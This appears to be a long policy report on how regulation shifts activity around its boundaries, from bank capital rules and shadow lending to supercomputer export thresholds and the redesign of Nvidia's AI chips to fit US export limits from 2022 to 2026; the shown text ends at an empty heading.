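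This history fits the boundary argument well, but it has no comparison group. Inflation, cheaper computers and the growth of wholesale markets would probably have helped money-market funds even without a ceiling.

### Vehicles that left the risk with the banks

The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), gave banks a reason to move loans as well as deposits. It sorted assets into a few broad risk classes, so a loan to a strong company required as much capital as a loan to a weak one. A careful bank would have chosen to hold less capital against the strong company's loan. Goodhart explains that this gave banks an incentive to sell their best loans, often to vehicles they had set up, and keep the worse ones.

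In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied conduits, the largest group of these vehicles. A typical conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay back, such as mortgages and securities backed by them. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, usually for 30 days or less. When the paper came due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money-market funds. By July 2007, investors held $1.3 trillion of this paper, making it the largest money-market instrument in the United States.

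Investors thought the paper was safe because the bank behind the conduit, its sponsor, promised to repay them. There were four kinds of promise:

| Guarantee | When the sponsor pays | US bank capital required before 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | Same as for the bank's own loans | 13% |
| Liquidity | Unless the conduit's assets are in default | None | 61% |
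| Extendible notes | As above, but the conduit can first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | None | 19% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the conduit also has other debt without a guarantee | None | 7% |

A liquidity guarantee protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee and required no capital. It was formally meant to cover only a temporary shortage of cash, so the bank did not have to pay once the assets were in default. But banks chose definitions of default that depended on slow-moving measures, such as credit ratings or the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The commercial paper nearly always came due before the assets met the definition, so the bank had to pay.

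The timing suggests that capital rules mattered. After the energy company Enron used similar vehicles to hide its debts and collapsed in 2001, US accounting authorities considered making banks put conduits back on their balance sheets, and the market stopped growing. In July 2004, bank regulators decided that conduit assets would not count towards capital requirements even if they returned to the balance sheet. They also required banks to hold only a tenth of the usual capital for liquidity guarantees. Paper that commercial banks guaranteed in this way then grew from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years.

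US banks also had to meet a limit on total assets relative to capital, regardless of risk. They could keep a conduit out of this calculation by selling its "expected loss" to an outside investor. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was small, about 0.1% of the assets by one estimate. A bank could therefore remove $1 billion of assets from its balance sheet by selling notes worth about $1 million, while keeping nearly all the risk of losses in a serious downturn.

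Acharya and colleagues tested the explanation on 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more conduits with liquidity guarantees. A ratio one standard deviation lower went with additional conduit paper equal to about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25%. Equity had no such relationship with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. If banks had wanted conduits as investments, the two guarantees should have followed a similar pattern. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own loans, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This matches the switching condition's prediction when C is zero, though two countries are a small sample.

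The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, investors had let about a third of the paper expire without buying more. Yet only 2.5% of it defaulted, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back.

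The sponsoring banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues put these at between $68 billion and $204 billion, but they based this range on an assumption that conduits lost 5% to 15% of their assets, not on the banks' accounts. Some banks had guaranteed more than they could easily afford. At the start of 2007, the conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion of paper outstanding, more than twice the bank's core capital of $31 billion. Moving loans into conduits had taken them outside the capital rule, but the banks still carried most of the risk that the rule was supposed to cover.

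### How much of the shift in mortgages came from regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators raised capital requirements and brought many lawsuits against banks over their mortgage lending. Meanwhile, non-banks' share of new US mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, according to Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*. Their share rose from 45% to 75% among mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves poorer and riskier borrowers.

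A rising non-bank share of lending doesn't prove leakage. If banks cut their lending from $70 billion to $30 billion while non-banks continue to lend $30 billion, the non-bank share rises from 30% to 50% even though no lending has moved.

Buchak and colleagues therefore compared counties. All banks faced the same national rules, but some had to add more capital than others, or had more trouble with lawsuits and supervisors, and these banks were more important in some counties than in others. The researchers found that banks withdrew more from counties where they were under more pressure, and that non-banks grew more there but filled only part of the gap.

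Technology was the main rival explanation for the growth of non-bank lending. Online lenders, known as "fintech" companies, went from almost nothing to about a third of non-bank mortgages by 2015. Non-banks face similar regulation whether or not they operate online, so comparing the two groups helps isolate the effect of technology. Fintech lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders, which suggests that their customers were paying for convenience.

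To separate the two causes, the researchers built a model of the market in which borrowers choose between lenders by price and quality. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of non-bank growth and technology for about 30%. The figures in an earlier draft were 55% and 35%. The researchers inferred the burden of regulation from changes in interest rates and market shares that other factors in the model can't explain, so the 60% could include the effects of anything else that made banks less willing to lend. The comparison between counties is stronger evidence that regulation contributed, though it gives no national percentage.

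A rule can also help non-banks without making banks' lending more expensive. Since the crisis, large US banks have had to hold enough liquid assets to survive a short period of heavy withdrawals. Securities made from FHA mortgages count favourably towards this requirement, so banks wanted more of them and their price rose. Non-banks, which make many of the underlying loans and sell them on, could then get a higher price for them, so they relaxed their standards and lent more. *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending* (Gete and Reher, 2020) estimates that this effect explains 22% of the growth in non-banks' share of the mortgage market between 2013 and 2015.

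Non-banks passed on much of their mortgage risk, keeping only about 5% of their loans, while banks kept about a quarter. Buchak and colleagues note that fintech lenders relied almost entirely on buyers and insurers with explicit or implicit government backing. Regulated banks had a smaller part in this market, but taxpayers were still exposed to its risk.

### Corporate loans and true sales

When a large company needs a loan, a group of lenders, called a syndicate, often shares it. Each lender owns part of the loan and can sell that part later. US regulators keep a confidential register of syndicated loans over $20 million that several supervised lenders share. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, used it to track who owned each loan from year to year between 1993 and 2014. Non-banks' share of term loans (loans of a fixed amount for a fixed period) rose from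 about 20% to 70%.

A bank might sell a loan because it needs capital or because the borrower is in trouble. To tell these reasons apart, the researchers compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. Since the borrower was the same, its problems couldn't explain why one bank sold and another didn't. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, especially when the loan was already in trouble and so required more capital. A one-standard-deviation fall in bank capital was associated with an increase of 3.25 percentage points in the share of a loan held by non-banks.

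Banks with little capital might also be badly managed in other ways. To account for this, the researchers used the US version of Basel III, the capital agreement that followed the crisis. Some of its details surprised the banks and left a few short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. These banks also sold more loans, and non-banks again bought the loans.

The study is good evidence that capital rules caused some sales, but it doesn't show how much of the rise from 20% to 70% they explain. Irani and colleagues say their account is only partial. Non-bank ownership grew fastest between 2002 and 2006, well before Basel III, when new funds that bought and repackaged corporate loans were attracting investors.

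The banks sold these loans to independent buyers, not to their own vehicles, and had no obligation to take them back, so the risk of default left the banks. But in the crisis of 2008, companies whose loans belonged to non-banks had more trouble renewing them. The effect was strongest where the owners, such as hedge funds and securities dealers, depended on money that investors could withdraw quickly. The prices of these loans also fell further. Irani and colleagues don't conclude that non-banks made the economy worse off overall, because non-banks may also have made credit cheaper in normal times.

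Supervisors can have a similar effect without changing the capital rules. In 2013, three US agencies published guidance on "leveraged" loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. It discouraged large banks, such as JPMorgan and Bank of America, from the riskiest deals. Seru (2019) reports in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* that non-banks made more of these loans instead. By 2017, four non-banks had more than 10% of the market, which had grown by over 40% in four years to a record $1.03 trillion. The market might have grown even faster without the guidance. The agencies later reversed parts of it after a government watchdog found that they had gone too far.

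Kim, Plosser and Santos studied the same guidance in 2018. According to Irani and colleagues' summary, they found that tighter standards for banks brought non-banks into the market, and that these non-banks may have borrowed from banks to fund their lending. If so, the banks were still financing risky companies, but indirectly, with the non-banks absorbing the first losses.

### Lending that stays with banks

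Some products stayed mostly with banks even under heavy pressure. A credit line lets a company borrow up to a limit whenever it wants, so the lender must always be able to find the money. Banks can do this easily because they have deposits and can borrow from the central bank. Irani and colleagues found that when a bank sold its share of a loan to a single buyer, non-banks bought about 70% of the term loans, while other banks bought about 92% of the credit lines. In the switching condition, V is small for a term loan and large for a credit line.

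Mortgages divide in a similar way. Government-backed companies buy most ordinary US mortgages, so a non-bank can make a loan, sell it within weeks and use the money for the next one. These companies don't buy "jumbo" mortgages, which exceed a legal size limit, so lenders usually have to keep them for years. By 2015, non-banks had almost half of the ordinary market but very little of the jumbo market. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, treat this as a basic limit on how far non-banks can replace banks.

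A large percentage increase can also be small in absolute terms. In 2010, a new accounting rule made US banks put more than $600 billion of assets, mostly consumer loans, back on their balance sheets. The banks therefore needed more capital and became stricter about personal loans. Seru cites a study by Tang, which found that LendingClub, a website where people lend to each other, received 25% more applications in the areas with the most affected banks. That was only seven more applications per 100,000 inhabitants. The rule closed one way around capital requirements and helped to open a much smaller one.

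### Measuring the regulatory perimeter

Arseneau and colleagues found that the regulated share of the US financial system grew between 1980 and 2020, although one might expect it to shrink if lending kept leaving regulated companies. They added up the assets of each type of financial company and sorted the companies by whether any agency supervises their financial soundness. The unsupervised share of assets stayed near 35% until the late 1990s and then fell to about 25%.

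Banks' share of supervised financial assets fell from about two-thirds in the early 1980s to a third by 2020. The share held by mutual funds, money-market funds and securities dealers grew from about 10% to almost 40%. These companies answer mainly to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which focuses more on how markets work than on whether each company could survive a crisis. Much of finance has therefore moved away from bank regulation but is still regulated.

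The growth of less regulated lending has weakened the tools that regulators use against financial crises. The Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and US regulators can require banks to hold extra capital when credit is growing too fast. The stress tests cover only about 20% of supervised assets, and the extra capital requirement covers about 35%.

The figures probably understate the unsupervised share because the study leaves out hedge funds and private equity firms, which the data don't report separately. The study also makes no claim about causes. For example, people save more for retirement through mutual funds than they did in 1980, and would have done so under almost any bank rules.

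A large total for "non-bank assets" is a poor estimate of how much lending has moved outside bank rules, because the definition can include companies that make no loans. Seru puts the European Union's shadow banking sector at €42.3 trillion in 2017, up from €26 trillion ten years earlier. That measure includes nearly every financial company except banks, insurers, pension funds and clearing houses. Investment funds make up about a third of it, and many of them hold shares for savers and do not lend.

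Shorter-term movements fit Goodhart's argument better than the long-term trend does. Unsupervised companies gained ground during the boom before 2008, but in the 1980s credit grew fastest when supervised companies were gaining ground. Arseneau and colleagues also see a shift towards supervised companies in early 2020, when the pandemic frightened investors, and suggest that it may be an example of money flowing back in a panic. The evidence is weak because the study's asset totals for those months are inconsistent.

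### How outside losses return to banks

Banks bore conduits' losses because they had explicitly guaranteed them. Goodhart thinks a bank may also rescue an affiliate it has no legal duty to support, because letting it fail would damage the bank's reputation. Even independent non-banks usually depend on banks for payments, emergency credit and other services.

In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Gustavo Pessoa describes how losses can spread through these connections. One such connection is the repurchase agreement, or repo, in which a fund sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. In effect, this is a loan secured by the bond. The lender lends a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut.

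With a haircut of 2%, a fund with $2 million of its own can hold bonds worth $100 million. If lenders become nervous and raise the haircut to 4%, the same $2 million supports only $50 million of bonds. The fund has to sell half of its holdings or find another $2 million, even if none of the bonds has lost value. When many funds sell at once, prices fall, and lenders may raise haircuts again.

Banks are exposed to this because they lend to funds through repos and credit lines, hold similar bonds, and trade with the funds as they sell. A bank can meet all its capital requirements and still suffer losses from a problem that began in a company its supervisor doesn't oversee. Pessoa describes this mechanism without measuring it, but the conduits of 2007 show that such losses can be large. He also points out that supervisors often can't see these connections in advance, because one agency watches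 the bank, another watches the fund, and neither has full data on the loans between them.

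## Export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s and 2000s

Earlier controls on computer exports are a closer precedent for AI chip rules than bank regulation is. From 1991, the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer by a single performance threshold, and buyers in many countries could get these machines only under strict conditions. Ordinary processors soon reached that threshold. The US government raised it seven times by 2002 and replaced the measure itself in 2006.

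### One number for every computer

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Supercomputers mattered to them mainly for nuclear weapons, codebreaking and submarine detection. In 1984, the United States and Japan made the first agreement specifically on supercomputers, which covered about ten of the fastest models by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, reports that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary because the two governments had not published the agreement's terms.

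In 1991, the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a measure CoCom had adopted the year before. CTP starts with the rate at which each processor can calculate with whole numbers and floating-point numbers, adjusted for the length of the numbers. It then adds these rates together, with an allowance for the efficiency processors lose by working together. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second.

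The formula uses only the hardware's specifications, so an official could rate any computer without running a program on it. CoCom's members had rejected benchmark tests because the results would depend on software. Total processing performance, the current measure for AI chips, has the same advantage.

CTP ignored memory size, the speed of input and output, physical size, reliability, and whether a machine could guarantee an answer in time, and it gave little weight to the connections between processors. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA test in which slightly over half of a set of programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations, whatever the workstation's CTP. Processing sonar signals used only about 10% of the speed of machines with many parallel processors. There was also no approved way to calculate a CTP for several separate computers on a network.

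### When a threshold is defensible

Goodman and colleagues argue that limits on fast computers make sense only if three conditions hold. Some important military problem must require such a computer, a hostile country must have the skills to use one for that problem, and governments must be able to control the machines. The first and third conditions limit where a threshold can be set.

The lower limit for an export threshold is the performance of the best computer that a restricted country can build itself or buy in a form that nobody can track. A threshold below this level burdens sellers and stops few buyers. The upper limit is the computing power needed for the least demanding important application above the lower limit. A threshold higher than that allows the export of machines that can run the application. Once computers that can't be tracked can run every important application, no threshold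 is worth having.

Whether a government can control a computer depends on how manufacturers build and sell it. Small, cheap machines are easy to move, and resellers often don't tell the manufacturer where the machines end up. Companies told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Some machines were also easy to expand. In 1994, a Silicon Graphics model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A buyer could purchase a version below the threshold and add processors later without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, though they thought one year might be more realistic for some models.

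On this basis, they put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. To find the upper limit, they asked military engineers how powerful a computer their work required. One group of applications, including sonar development and radar image processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. A defensible threshold therefore existed in 1995, but the range was narrow and its lower limit was expected to rise soon.

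The estimates of military needs are the weaker half of the study. In three months, the researchers reviewed data on about 700 applications but could interview only a small fraction of the teams. Engineers usually want more computing power and seldom think about the minimum they need. The computing power an application needs also falls as software improves, much as the training compute for a given AI capability does.

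Even so, the study undermined the traditional case for the controls. It found that computers beyond the reach of export controls could already handle a very large share of military applications, including the design of a first nuclear weapon and most codebreaking. The case for controls remained strongest for computers that had to work in real time on ships and aircraft, which had little room or electricity for a large collection of ordinary machines.

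### How the limit rose

The study became a basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. The limits on the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, were the most contested. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the changes.

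| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | The US-Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Sales to civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Sales to civilian buyers in third-tier countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Sales to third-tier countries |
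| January 2001 | 85,000 | Sales to third-tier countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Sales to third-tier countries |

Between 1996 and 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Until 2000, military buyers there had a lower limit, which began at 2,000 MTOPS.

Ordinary products drove most of these changes. By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was building workstations above the 195 MTOPS threshold, and one of its employees challenged President Clinton about the rule when he visited the company. In about 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS to be on sale within months. Any computer containing one would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers. Intel's Itanium chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, which reportedly explains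 the figure chosen in 2002. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers.

The law made it harder for the limits to keep up with faster computers. After 1997, the president had to justify each increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, then wait six months for it to take effect. At the rate computers were improving, a suitable limit would have risen by about a third during the wait. FAS's *Export Control News* records that in February 2000 the White House asked to shorten the period to one month so that officials would not spend "every six months going back to the drawing board".

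The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) judged that advances in computing had already made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, and suggested indexing the levels instead. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year, and said that governments tended to put reviews off until industry pressure built up.

### Networks, home-built machines and evasion

Buyers who couldn't get a fast computer could connect several slower ones. Goodman and colleagues saw no practical way to control such clusters, because the parts were ordinary products and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. But the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather models, whose parts must constantly exchange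 results. In most of the tests the researchers reviewed, performance improved reasonably with up to 8 to 12 machines, but few programs gained much from adding more.

For this reason, they didn't use the performance of clusters to set the lower limit for a threshold. Yet they estimated that about two-thirds of the military research programs they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of computers whose export could not be controlled. A rule on individual machines could therefore work for some applications and be useless for others at the same MTOPS level.

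A second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that an enforceable limit would severely delay. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the study, it listed the networking of smaller systems among the advances that made export controls harder.

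Some countries built their own machines. India had bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in the 1980s, but the conditions of the sale kept other scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, and partly because foreign supercomputers were expensive, Indian engineers built the Param 8600, introduced in 1992. It combined 64 processing units made from commercially available Western chips and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second. The controls thus helped to create a new supplier. India installed more than 30 Param systems at home and abroad, including some in Russia, Germany and Canada.

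Others broke the rules. After the United States refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, a Russian weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines. Russia agreed two years later to move them to a civilian centre. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute. The institute returned it that year. American officials were supposed to check where exported machines ended up, but in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. McLoughlin and Fergusson don't estimate how many diversions went undetected, so these cases can't show how common evasion was.

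### What the auditors criticised

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not identified how particular countries might use fast computers for defence, or at what performance levels. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO later found that officials were raising the limits because faster machines were available, without clearly assessing the security risks. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

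In the same statement of about 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security partly answered GAO by reporting that the security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computers that were useful for military work and those that were not. If that is right, GAO was asking for a number that doesn't exist, but the limit had also lost much of its connection to military needs and had come to follow the computer market.

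GAO also criticised MTOPS in a December 2000 report, calling it outdated because it depended on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory and move it between processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, concluded in 2001 that no measure of hardware would be adequate once buyers could link ordinary machines. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software would work better. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

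### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary successor to CoCom, agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). The US adopted it in April 2006, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out. The formula is

APP = Σ (W × R)

where R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, W is a weight for the type of processor, and the sum covers all the processors in the computer. R counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that many scientific simulations need. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in "weighted teraflops".

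According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the president told Congress that APP was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order supercomputers from ordinary commercial systems. Its weights help separate the two because vector processors were typical of specialised machines such as Cray's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* gives the new limit as 0.75 weighted teraflops. An ordinary processor that performs four 64-bit operations per cycle at 3 gigahertz has a peak speed of 0.012 trillion operations per second, which gives it an APP of 0.0036. A computer would need about 208 of these processors to reach the limit, or about 69 vector processors of the same speed. A server with 32 of the ordinary processors would have an APP of about 0.12, far below the limit, whereas the 32-chip Itanium server had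 been right at the old limit. The new measure therefore probably loosened the controls as well as refining them.

APP still has no term for memory or for the connections between processors, and a fixed limit on it became outdated, as MTOPS limits had. Wassenaar's members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the US president did not report the change to Congress until February 2011, as Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records. The members agreed to raise it again in 2015.

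APP would also be a poor measure for limiting AI chips, because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip with very fast 16-bit arithmetic and little 64-bit capacity would have a low APP even if it were very useful for training.

### How AI chips differ

In the 1990s, Intel, IBM, Sun, Digital, Hewlett-Packard and others made processors that could be used in supercomputers, and sold them in ordinary workstations or personal computers through large dealer networks. Far fewer companies make leading AI chips today. In a 2005 report, the U.S. Department of Commerce saw no particular difficulty in enforcing controls on advanced machines that a few companies produced in small numbers, but expected trouble if the limits fell behind advances in computing and began to cover mass-market products.

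AI chips meet only half of that description. Few companies make them, but Nvidia alone produced an estimated one million or more H20s in 2024. That is hundreds of times the number of machines that computer companies already found hard to track in 1995. Chips are also much easier to move than supercomputers.

Frontier AI training is in one respect easier to regulate, because it needs so much hardware. In the Russian case, sixteen diverted computers were enough to worry American officials. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of AI chips or more, so a buyer who obtains a few is still far from having enough. The number needed also grows each year, while many of the military problems of the 1990s stayed the same size. American engineers, for example, designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the rating of a single Itanium chip.

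This advantage is weaker if the aim is to deny a particular capability rather than the frontier, because the compute needed for that capability falls over time. Slow connections may also be less of an obstacle with methods like DiLoCo than they were for the weather models of 1995.

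## How AI chips were redesigned to fit export limits, 2022 to 2026

Computer makers in the 1990s mostly pressed the US government to raise its export limits. Since 2022, Nvidia has also designed chips to fit under them. After the limits of 2022 and 2023, it made chips for China that reduced what each rule measured and kept most of their other capabilities. From 2025, the bigger changes came from the government, which allowed or refused particular chips regardless of the general limits. Only the redesigns show how well a threshold withstands attempts to get around it, because a sale that officials approve is a change of policy.

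### October 2022: speed and links together

The first rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links with a total bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and links of 600 gigabytes per second, and the H100 is well above both limits. Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

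Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the new chips as basically identical to the restricted ones. The H800 also lost speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training language models. Complying by cutting the chip's overall arithmetic speed instead would have reduced performance much more. An H100 would have to lose about 70% of that speed to fall below a TPP of 4,800, while the slower links added at most about a third to the training time in the earlier example with eight chips.

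Requiring both conditions had the advantage of leaving out gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has fast arithmetic but no fast links to other chips.

### October 2023: speed and density

A year later, the government dropped the link test. Without it, the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090 were all over the limit. The new rule combined TPP with performance density in the two tiers described earlier, and the January 2025 rule kept the same thresholds.

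The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding a TPP limit by making chips smaller. Suppose Nvidia replaced the H100 with four chips, each a quarter of the size. Together they would match its speed, and each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the limit of 4,800. But each would still have the H100's density of 19.4, and chips of that speed fall into the stricter tier if their density is 5.92 or more. To escape both tiers, Nvidia would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP below 1,600, where the density test no longer applies, and then package and connect them all.

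The highest TPP a data-centre chip can have without falling into either tier depends on the size of its die. For dies up to 500 square millimetres, TPP must be below 1,600. Between 500 and 750, the limit rises by 3.2 per additional square millimetre, and above 750 it stays at 2,400. It rises again only above 1,500 square millimetres, which is larger than a factory can print as a single die.

Nvidia designed three data-centre chips for China under this rule: the H20, the L20 and the L2. Their published specifications put each just below the limit for its size.

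| Chip | Die area (square millimetres) | TPP | Limit for a die of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 295 | 1,544 | 1,600 |
| L20 | 609 | 1,912 | 1,949 |
| H20 | 814 | 2,368 | 2,400 |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the limit. The density test alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600 on this die (3.2 × 814), so the TPP limit constrained the chip's performance.

This is bunching, although three products are too few to test statistically. Nvidia also changed what it cut when the rule changed, which is further evidence. It slowed the links between chips under the 2022 rule, which measured link speed. After the 2023 rule dropped that measure, the H20 had the full 900 gigabytes per second again but about 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100. It also had larger and faster memory, which makes it quicker than the H100 at generating text for a single user.

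The rule also gives chipmakers a reason to leave silicon unused. The H20 would be cheaper to make on a smaller die of 700 square millimetres, but its TPP would then have to stay below 2,240. Disabling parts of a large die may cost Nvidia less than it seems, because a product that needs few working cores can use dies that would otherwise be scrapped. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that manufacturers routinely build spare cores into large chips and switch off the defective ones.

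### The same die as a gaming card

The density limits apply only to chips that the manufacturer designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card just has to stay below a TPP of 4,800. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a Berkeley paper that argues against hardware limits, calculates that the RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia therefore had to cut the card's speed by just over 9% to sell it in China, and did so with the RTX 4090D.

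The RTX 4090D and the L20 use the same die design. The export rules allow that design a TPP of up to 1,949 in a data-centre chip and almost 4,800 in a gaming card. At 4,800, its density would be 7.9, which would put a data-centre chip in the stricter tier.

Gaming cards are still awkward for training large models. They have less memory than data-centre chips, and Nvidia's software prevents them from exchanging data directly, so the data has to go through the computer's main processor. Gupta and colleagues point out that the block on direct exchange exists only in the software. In June 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp released modified software that removed it from the RTX 4090. The physical connection is still much slower than a data-centre chip's, but a rule that treats gaming cards as a separate category depends partly on software that buyers can modify.

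### December 2024: memory sold separately

Chip companies buy high-bandwidth memory as finished stacks and mount them beside the processor. In December 2024, the US government restricted exports of the stacks themselves if they deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this limit generally allows HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricts newer versions.

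The limit doesn't apply to memory already in the same package as a processor. In that case, only the processor's TPP and density count, so the H20 stayed legal with all its memory. The rule mainly affected Chinese companies that make their own AI chips, such as Huawei. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a study by a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, reports that every Huawei AI chip that outsiders are known to have taken apart contained South Korean memory. The manufacturers had sold it before the restrictions tightened. IFP expected China to make enough of this memory in 2026 for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip.

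No manufacturer had to redesign a product in response to the December 2024 rule. Instead, buyers stockpiled chips beforehand, as they often do when they expect a restriction. Gupta and colleagues cite an August 2024 Reuters report that Chinese companies were building up supplies of Samsung's high-end chips.

### 2025: licences for the H20 and a refusal for the B30A

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was below both tiers. In July, the government said it would grant licences. IFP describes the quantities it approved as limited. Both decisions applied only to the H20 and left the general limits on TPP and density unchanged.

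By October, the Chinese government had become the bigger obstacle. Its regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, apparently to make companies use Chinese chips.

Nvidia did not design its next product for China, the B30A, to fit the limits. According to press reports, it would have had one processor die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the B300. IFP estimates that the B30A would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, based on the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which frontier developers used more often at the time, it would have been between seven and eight times as fast.

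The B30A would have been half as fast as the B300 but also about half the price, so a buyer could have bought twice as many for the same money. IFP calculates that a training cluster of B30As would have cost about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. President Trump had suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a version of Nvidia's newest chips with 30% to 50% "off", a reduction that buyers could have made up for at little extra expense at such a price. In November, his administration decided not to allow the B30A.

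### January 2026: a limit that fits the H200

In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation. The rule of 15 January 2026 then opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, is closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials evidently decided which products to allow and then set the limits just above them, much as the 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 Itanium chips.

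The B30A would meet the memory limit because its bandwidth would be half the B300's, or 4,000 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be about 18,000, within the limit, if only 8-bit arithmetic counted, but its 4-bit speed raises the figure to about 28,000, above the limit. Under the earlier rules, Nvidia's obvious response would have been to disable the 4-bit circuits and sell the chip under a new name.

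Other conditions in the 2026 rule make that difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, measured by total TPP. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The exporter must also explain any change to the product's specifications since its launch. Nvidia could not have sold the A800, the H800 or the H20 under these conditions.

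Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and that the chips are not for military users. The review covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. The presumption of denial remains for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they must first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

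### Approvals and deliveries

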